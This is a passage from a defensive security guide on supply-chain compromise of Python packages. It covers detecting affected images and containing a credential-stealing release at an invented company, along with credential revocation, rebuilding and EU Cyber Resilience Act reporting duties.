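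Dependency-Track's analysis does not depend on whether an image is still in use. According to Dependency-Track, version 4.14 analyses every stored component once a day, and version 5.1 runs continuously and picks up projects that are due.

A team should check that its alerts cover malicious releases, because many of these never get a CVE number. It can test any product that accepts SBOMs with the harmless file described earlier, an SBOM that lists LiteLLM 1.82.8.

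Archiving an image can destroy evidence. When someone archives an image in AWS's registry, Inspector closes the image's findings and deletes them after three days. Before archiving a malicious image to take it out of use, the team should export its findings and SBOM.

### Blocking affected images

A Kubernetes component called an admission controller can check each request to start a workload and refuse it. Microsoft made this kind of blocking generally available in Defender for Cloud in January (Future_Kortor, 2026, *Guarding Kubernetes Deployments*). The controller compares each image's scan results with rules the team writes. In audit mode, Defender for Cloud records violations but lets the workload start. Deny mode blocks the workload and may add one or two seconds to each deployment. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode so that a team can see which services a rule would have stopped.

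The block would not have kept the support agent out of the cluster at 20:50 on 17 November, because nobody had yet reported the release. After a report, it prevents the cluster from starting more copies of the image and developers from deploying an old build, but it does not stop the 14 containers already running. It can also cause an outage, because a service whose image is blocked cannot replace a container that crashes. That risk is usually acceptable for an image containing a stealer, but the service's owner should know about it beforehand.

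Rules based on CVE severity have the same weakness as alerts based on CVEs. In an emergency, it is better to block the exact image, which Microsoft's rules can do. Teams can currently manage these rules only through Microsoft's web portal, so a script cannot add one.

Some workloads have no such check. Cortex Cloud can block only Kubernetes images, on clusters where the team has installed its connector and turned on admission control. For everything else, it creates an issue instead, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud workload preventive action*. The check can also be off without anyone noticing. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide lists a sensor missing from the cluster as one possible cause. A team can test whether the check is working by trying to deploy a harmless image that breaks a rule.

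### How the connection fails

#### Missing or mismatched digests

Several tools match images by tag instead of digest. The open-source sbom operator, for example, sets the project's version in Dependency-Track to the image's tag, or to the digest if there is no tag. A second build under the same tag would therefore overwrite the first one's SBOM.

Even a correct digest may fail to match. An image built for several types of processor has one digest for the whole set and another for each version in it, so an SBOM filed under one digest won't match a container that reports another. The hash may also be in an unexpected place. In AWS's CycloneDX sample, the field that should describe the image is empty and the hash is in the `imageId` property. The jq query from the previous section would find a malicious package in such a file but wouldn't print the image's name or hash.

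According to Cartography's *AIBOM Configuration*, if an inventory of AI components refers to an image that is not in the graph, Cartography keeps the record and marks it `image_matched = false`. This is sensible, but a team should count such records regularly because a search by workload will miss them.

#### Duplicate findings

The support agent could produce 16 alerts about one package: one from the build, one from the registry and one from each of the 14 containers. That number would double if a tool treated LiteLLM's PYSEC and MAL records, which identify the same attack, as separate problems. Imported static-analysis results can add to the confusion because Cortex Cloud makes them "indistinguishable from native scanner findings" for triage and reporting, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Generic 3rd Party AppSec Collector* (2025).

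Findings with the same package URL, advisory and image digest can safely be merged into one entry. The entry should keep the list of affected workloads, or merging will hide the email service's access to the secret store.

#### Accounts that nobody connected

A platform covers only the cloud accounts and repositories that somebody has connected to it. A trial account that a developer opened for an agent experiment is easy to forget, and the platform won't raise an alert that it's missing. Comparing the connected accounts with the finance department's list of cloud bills is a good way to find such gaps. Teams should also compare the connected repositories with an independent list, because Cortex Cloud can attach imported findings only to repositories it has already scanned.

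#### Stale snapshots

A machine scanned at 20:30 on 17 November, five minutes before the first malicious release appeared, would have shown a clean result until about the same time the next day. Each result should therefore include the time of its scan, and the team should treat any scan from before the attack as missing. Microsoft says Defender for Cloud also skips machines that are switched off, so a stopped machine can keep an old result for weeks.

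#### A scanner with broad credentials

The platform needs permission to copy disks in order to scan them. Microsoft publishes the permissions that Defender for Cloud uses. On AWS, its scanner may create snapshots of any disk in the account and change who has access to a snapshot. It may delete only snapshots that carry its own label, but this restriction doesn't apply to creating or sharing them. The Azure role is read-only but can still obtain the contents of disks. If the team turns on scanning for disks encrypted with the team's own keys, the scanner can also use those keys.

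An intruder who took over the scanner could therefore copy disks that contain `.env` files, saved logins and customer data. The theft of LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy began with much less access. A team can reduce the risk by refusing permissions for features it doesn't use, especially permission to change cloud settings, and by setting alerts for snapshots shared with unfamiliar accounts. The platform's database also needs protection because a thief could use it to find which services can read secrets.

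### Vendors' discovery and prevalence claims

After the March attack, Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reported that LiteLLM was "present in 36% of cloud environments". It cites only "our data" for this figure and does not define an environment or explain how Wiz counted. The figure presumably comes from Wiz's customers, who may not be typical, and it appears to include every version of LiteLLM, whether or not it was running.

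The 36% figure therefore roughly measures how many companies had a reason to check, not how many installed a malicious release, since many of them would have had a pinned or older version. Read's figure of at most 50 captured requests in November is more useful because it comes from the attack itself.

According to Wiz's post on LiteLLM, the malicious releases were on PyPI from about 8:30 to 11:25 UTC. The first one actually appeared at 10:39, and PyPI's figures indicate that they were available until about 13:11. A customer who searched logs only for the hours in the post would have missed nearly two hours of installs. Early incident posts are often wrong about such details, so teams should repeat their searches when the registry publishes its own account.

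Vendors also offer to find AI agents and models that nobody has registered. How well this works depends on where the product looks:

| Product | How it finds AI components | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | Searches code for known frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, and reads the `/app` folder of Docker images | Agents in another folder or built on an unfamiliar framework |
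| Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS | Links AI assets to cloud identities and their access | Agents that use only a model provider's key |
| Google's k8s-aibom | Watches Kubernetes clusters for running AI workloads | Laptops, virtual machines and build jobs outside the cluster |

*The State of AI* describes the Cisco and Palo Alto products, and *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) introduces Google's, which is open source and runs without special privileges. The last column is inferred from those descriptions, not tested. A buyer can get better evidence by deploying a few harmless agents, such as one in an unusual folder, one that uses only a model key and one that runs for five minutes, and checking which ones the product finds.

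Another open-source scanner, agent-bom, links a vulnerable package to the tool server that contains it, the credentials that server can see and the agents that use it. Those are the right connections for judging the damage from a compromised tool server. Socket's *agent-bom* lists a single maintainer and 611 downloads a week. An attacker who took over that maintainer's account could turn the scanner into data-stealing malware, so it needs the same precautions as an SBOM generator.

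### When a smaller team can do without a CNAPP

A team with one cloud account, one or two clusters and a few dozen images can probably manage without a CNAPP. It needs an SBOM for every build, an open-source Dependency-Track server to search them, the cluster query above and its cloud provider's own scanner. A short table of each service's owner, internet exposure and permissions can supply the rest if somebody updates it at every deployment. The open-source tools are free to download, but someone has to maintain several programs and keep their identifiers consistent.

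A platform is more worth buying when different teams run their own cloud accounts, or when permissions have become too complex to work out by hand. To judge whether it needs one, a company can pick the digest of one running image and time how long it takes to list every container that uses it, the people responsible and the secrets each container can read. If two people can do that in half an hour, the money is probably better spent on sensors for build runners or on replacing long-lived keys. If staff at the invented company, which has 600 images, needed most of a day to fill in the table of three services, a CNAPP would probably be worth the cost.

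## Containing a compromise and recovering from it

By the morning of 18 November, the invented company knows that an image-build runner, five test runners and a laptop installed a malicious `agent-framework` release, and that 14 containers run an affected image. It now has to stop the theft, cancel any credentials the attacker already holds and bring its services back on clean machines. The order matters. For example, if someone puts a new key on a machine that still has the stealer's start-up file, the stealer can take that key the next time Python starts.

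### The order of the response

1. Stop new installations. This takes minutes, and until it is done the list of affected machines can keep growing.
2. Isolate the affected machines so that the stealer can't send out anything more.
3. Preserve evidence, because the later steps destroy it.
4. Revoke credentials, starting with the most powerful, and issue new ones only to clean machines.
5. Rebuild from known-good versions.
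6. Check the logs for misuse of the stolen credentials.
7. Report the incident. The full report comes last, but a first notice may be due within 24 hours.

Isolating a machine does not stop an attacker from using a key already stolen from it. A team with enough people should therefore start revoking credentials immediately, and a small team should revoke its two or three most dangerous credentials before spending hours copying disks.

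Taylor, writing for Microsoft, recommends a shorter sequence: replacing every credential the environment could reach, rebuilding from a clean image, then reviewing the audit logs. This works only if the new credentials stay off the old machines, a condition Taylor does not state explicitly.

### Stopping new installations

A rule that blocks version 1.26.1 would have been out of date within about half an hour, when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2. It is safer to have the registry proxy allow only 1.26.0 until the maintainers explain how they removed the attacker's access. Taylor likewise tells users to stay on 1.26.0 until Microsoft gives further guidance. While users stay on 1.26.0, security fixes in later versions won't arrive automatically, so somebody has to watch for them.

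After removing a bad release, maintainers should also remove unfamiliar accounts, revoke every publishing token and check the trusted-publishing settings before they consider the attack over. Until then, quarantining the whole project protects users better than deleting one release, because it prevents anyone from uploading another.

A release that an incident report describes as "yanked" may still be installable. StepSecurity, for example, says Microsoft "yanked" the three malicious durabletask releases. On PyPI, a yanked release disappears from ordinary version searches, but an installer can still fetch it if a lock file names that exact version. Teams should therefore block malicious releases themselves, even after they are yanked.

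The company also pauses its update bot and any automatic merging, and turns off shared build caches. A cache can hold a complete virtual environment, including the start-up file, and a job can restore that environment without installing anything from PyPI or the proxy.

### Isolating machines and keeping evidence

Affected machines should lose all outgoing network access, except to the team's own investigation tools. In a cloud, the block should also cover the internal address from which a workload requests identity tokens. Blocking only the addresses listed in an advisory is weak isolation. It would have worked against the November stealer, which had only one address, but StepSecurity found that the durabletask malware sent its data out through several channels, and Akamai reports that the malicious telnyx release used a different server from the LiteLLM attack three days earlier.

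Deleting an affected container does not stop the stealer, because Kubernetes starts a replacement from the same image and the stealer runs again when Python starts. The company therefore first blocks outgoing traffic from all 14 containers. It then keeps one container from each service for investigation and shuts down the other 11 by setting the services to run no copies. This takes the website chat, the email replies and the staff help desk offline, which is acceptable for a few hours given what the stealer could reach.

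If the team has the skills to examine a machine's memory, the machine should stay switched on until someone has copied it. Otherwise a disk copy is enough. The team should also save the malicious wheel from the proxy before clearing the proxy's store. LiteLLM instructs users to remove the start-up file immediately, then investigate the machine and preserve evidence. Copying the disk first is better, because the file's timestamps help show when the stealer could first have run.

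The six build runners are gone or soon will be, so their evidence is in logs kept elsewhere, such as the job records, the proxy's downloads, the source repository's audit log and the cloud account's sign-ins. Some of these expire quickly. The free edition of Microsoft's identity service has traditionally kept sign-in records for only seven days. Taylor's advice to review logs from 17 November onward appeared eight days after the attack, too late for a company on that edition that had not exported its sign-in records.

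### Why downgrading is not enough

Using pip in the affected environment to replace version 1.26.1 with 1.26.0 starts the stealer again before pip has removed anything. JFrog found the same problem with `pip uninstall`. According to KBY Technologies, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends removal tools that do not execute `.pth` files.

Some of the official advice carries the same risk. The first check on LiteLLM's page is `pip show litellm`, which would start the stealer again on a machine with version 1.82.8. Taylor suggests looking at `pip freeze` output. Reading a saved copy is harmless, but running the command again starts Python. Switching to uv doesn't reliably prevent this, because uv may start the environment's Python to check its version. An investigator who has to run Python in that environment can use its `-S` option, which skips `.pth` files, though examining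 a copy of the disk from another machine is safer.

Removing the package also leaves behind anything the malicious code added later, because an installer deletes only the files it put there. A package list that no longer includes the compromised version is therefore weak evidence that the machine is clean. In the telnyx compromise, Akamai describes a remote access tool that lets an attacker run further commands on the machine. The durabletask code was a loader for what StepSecurity calls a modular intrusion framework, with 17 source files and separate collectors for each major cloud provider. The LiteLLM malware could spread into a Kubernetes cluster.

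Completely removing a compromised library doesn't recover the stolen credentials. Taylor says not to downgrade in place, and to treat the machine, container or build job as compromised.

### Revoking credentials

#### Tokens that the cloud issues on request

Replacing a password or an API key makes the old one useless, but the November stealer also requested new access tokens from Azure. As SafeDep said in The Hacker News, "Rotating stored secrets does not cover those." The workload's managed identity has no stored password for the team to change, and an access token works until it expires.

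Access tokens for Azure managed identities can remain valid for about 24 hours. A token issued at 20:50 on 17 November could still have worked for nearly 12 hours when the company's team started at nine the next morning. Nobody can revoke such a token early, so the team has to make it useless by removing the identity's permissions. It can then create a new identity for the rebuilt service. Removing permissions usually takes effect within minutes, but permissions granted through group membership can last hours longer.

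Responders can use the list of services for which the stealer requested tokens to decide which access to remove first. According to Read, the list included the secrets vault, Azure's container registry, Azure DevOps and the interface for managing cloud resources. Depending on the identity's permissions, a thief could use the tokens to read other secrets, replace a container image or change a build.

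KBY Technologies adds that StepSecurity had not confirmed that Azure issued any token to the stealer. But a company can't safely assume the requests failed, because a workload with a working managed identity would normally receive a token.

Version 1.26.2 could also reach Azure accounts that trust a GitHub Actions workflow. The company has to suspend that trust to stop new token exchanges, and remove the permissions behind it to deal with access that the attacker may already have obtained.

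#### The invented company's list

The stealer took what each machine could read, so the list starts from machines. Suppose that three of the test runners had installed 1.26.1 and two had installed 1.26.2:

| Order | Where | What the stealer could reach | Revoke first | Logs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image-build runner | Permission to upload container images | Upload permission | Image uploads since 20:35 UTC |
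| 2 | Laptop | npm publishing token, Git login, Azure login | npm token, then the logins | npm releases, repository audit log, Azure sign-ins |
| 3 | Email replies, 4 containers | Secret store, through a managed identity | The identity's access, then every secret it could read | Reads from the secret store, mail-server logins |
| 4 | Two test runners with 1.26.2 | Azure test account, through the workflow; a test model key | Azure's trust in the workflow and its permissions | Azure sign-ins by that workflow |
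| 5 | Website chat, 8 containers | Order database password, model key | Database password | Database logins, model usage |
| 6 | Three test runners with 1.26.1 | A test model key | Model key | Model usage |
| 7 | Staff help desk, 2 containers | Model key | Model key | Model usage |

The first credentials to replace are those that can change software or unlock other credentials. A thief with the image-build runner's permission could put malicious code into the images the company is about to rebuild. With the npm token, a thief could publish malicious packages to the company's own users. A stolen model key mostly costs money, so the company can lower its spending limit at once and replace the key later that day.

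The email service produces the longest list, because the team has to replace every secret its identity could read. If the secret store's log shows that nobody read most of them, the team can spread the work over several days. But Azure's store keeps this log only if somebody turned it on beforehand, and without it the team has to assume that the attacker read all of them.

The team can't rely on the developer's memory to establish which keys were exposed on the laptop, because the stealer also read other processes' environment variables and may have taken keys that belonged to unrelated programs. On the test runners, the job's repository token expired when the job finished, but an attacker could have used it before then to add a branch or a comment. The repository's audit log for those minutes would show this.

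A job log records what the job printed but rarely which secrets it read. For each runner that no longer exists, the team therefore opens the workflow file from the commit that ran, lists every secret available to that job, and revokes them all. The current version of the file may lack a secret that someone removed after the job ran.

#### When a credential is missed

Forgetting to change one compromised credential can undo the rest of the recovery. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, attributes the June attack on Microsoft's repositories to compromised credentials that someone had forgotten to change. Akamai likewise thinks the attackers who compromised LiteLLM reused stolen credentials to publish the malicious telnyx release.

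To avoid this, each credential on the list needs a named person to confirm that the old version no longer works. Many services allow two valid keys at once, so the old key may still work after a new one is issued. The team should try the old key from a clean machine and check that the service refuses it.

### Rebuilding from known-good versions

The company builds its new images on a fresh runner without caches, using a lock file from before 17 November that contains `agent-framework` 1.26.0 and its hash. A lock file made after the attack would probably be fine too, but the older one doesn't depend on anything the attacker could have touched. The team also refers to the base image by digest and checks that nobody used the build runner's stolen permission to upload a new copy.

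After building the new images, the team generates an SBOM for each, searches the SBOMs for the malicious releases and deploys the services with new credentials. It wipes the laptop and reinstalls the operating system. The developer can restore documents and source code from a backup, but should recreate the virtual environments and login files. After exporting the evidence, the team deletes the old images and any copies of the malicious releases in the proxy and pip's caches.

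It can be difficult to decide which version is good while an investigation is open. LiteLLM published hashes for 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images that its maintainers had compared with the source code. LiteLLM says the audit went back to version 1.78.0, but its list of PyPI hashes starts at 1.81.3, so users of older PyPI releases had no published hashes to check theirs against. The maintainers have also signed their container images since version 1.83.0. They recommend getting the public key for verifying signatures from a fixed commit, because an attacker who could change the repository might otherwise replace the key.

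Because the repository for Microsoft's framework was offline, users had to rely on the company's statement that version 1.26.0 is clean and on that version's release date, five days before the attack.

### Checking for misuse

Investigators search for misuse from the time the compromised library was first installed. They look for logins from unfamiliar places and for changes that would let an attacker return after the stolen credential is revoked, such as a new user account, access token, workflow file or email forwarding rule.

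A first week without suspicious activity is little evidence that a victim is safe, since the token stolen from Trivy went unused for about three weeks. Someone other than the thief may also use the stolen credentials. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack. A victim that at first checked only for copied data might therefore face extortion or encrypted files later.

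Revoked credentials can still help defenders. If the service records failed logins, an attempt to use an old key shows that the stolen data reached somebody. An alert for such attempts takes little effort to run, and the company can leave it on for months. A lack of attempts is weaker evidence that nobody has the data, since the attacker may have tested the keys before the company revoked them, or never tried them.

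### How LiteLLM, Microsoft and PyPI responded

| | LiteLLM's maintainers | Microsoft | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed public account | Within days, with updates on 25, 26, 27 and 30 March | 25 November, eight days after the attack | 2 April, nine days after the LiteLLM attack |
| Cause | Probably Trivy | Not stated | A token exposed through Trivy |
| Main advice to victims | Replace all secrets, remove the start-up file, investigate the machine | Replace all credentials, rebuild, review logs | – |
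| Changes to prevent a repeat | New maintainers and credentials, rebuilt pipeline, signed images | Not stated | Guidance on lock files, waiting periods and trusted publishing |

LiteLLM's maintainers told users more, and sooner. They named a suspected cause, hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate, and kept a dated record of changes to their page. Moving quickly also led them to understate how long the malicious releases were available and to give weaker advice than Microsoft's on cleaning a machine.

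Microsoft's instructions for victims were better but came late. On 22 November, the only public comment KBY Technologies could find was Microsoft's statement to The Register that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". For more than a week, users depended mainly on security companies for advice on what to replace. Those companies had published the essential details within hours, but a team that waited for Microsoft's instructions would have left stolen credentials working for eight days.

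PyPI's report is the most useful for judging the response because it includes PyPI's own delays. PyPI staff also worked with the maintainers of LiteLLM and telnyx to replace tokens and remove releases. The report's advice is mostly about prevention, so a victim would have needed LiteLLM's page or a security company's post for clean-up instructions.

A maintainer in the same position could combine these approaches. The first notice needs only the affected versions, the known times and an instruction to isolate the machine and revoke its credentials. The maintainer can explain the cause later, as long as the first notice states that it is unknown and that another malicious release may follow.

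### When the release is only vulnerable

An accidental flaw needs a simpler response. The team patches the affected systems, or restricts access to them until a patch exists, then looks for signs of earlier exploitation. It needs to revoke credentials only if it finds such signs, or if the logs are too poor to rule out exploitation on an exposed system.

Teams can have less than a day to respond to an advisory. In March 2026, the first attacks on Langflow came roughly 20 hours after the advisory. A team running Langflow on the internet could have put it behind a company login or taken it offline within the first hour, then tested the new version without hurrying. That would have disabled its public flows for a while.

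### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, including those that have put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. Both duties also cover products already on the market, even though most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027.

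| | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers send these reports to ENISA and a national incident-response team through a single platform that ENISA runs. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the harm.

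Whether the invented company has to report depends on what it sells. If it uses its support agent only to answer its own customers, it is probably not a manufacturer under the Act, though data-protection law may require a separate notice if the attacker reached personal data. If it sells the agent as software that customers in the EU install, and shipped the affected image, the incident would very likely count as severe. A team that confirmed this at 09:00 on 18 November would have to send the early warning by 09:00 on 19 November and the fuller notification by 09:00 on 21 November. Few companies will have finished revoking credentials by the first deadline, so one person should handle the reports while the others continue responding to the incident.

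An unpaid maintainer who publishes a library outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer under the Act. Organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use fall into a separate category, open-source software stewards. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the software. They must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development, so a foundation might have to report a compromised build server.

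The start date for stewards is less clear than for manufacturers. The Act sets an early start date for Article 14, which contains the reporting duty, but not for Article 24, which extends that duty to stewards. On that wording, stewards need not report until 11 December 2027, but a foundation should check the European Commission's guidance before relying on that date. The Act exempts stewards from its fines.
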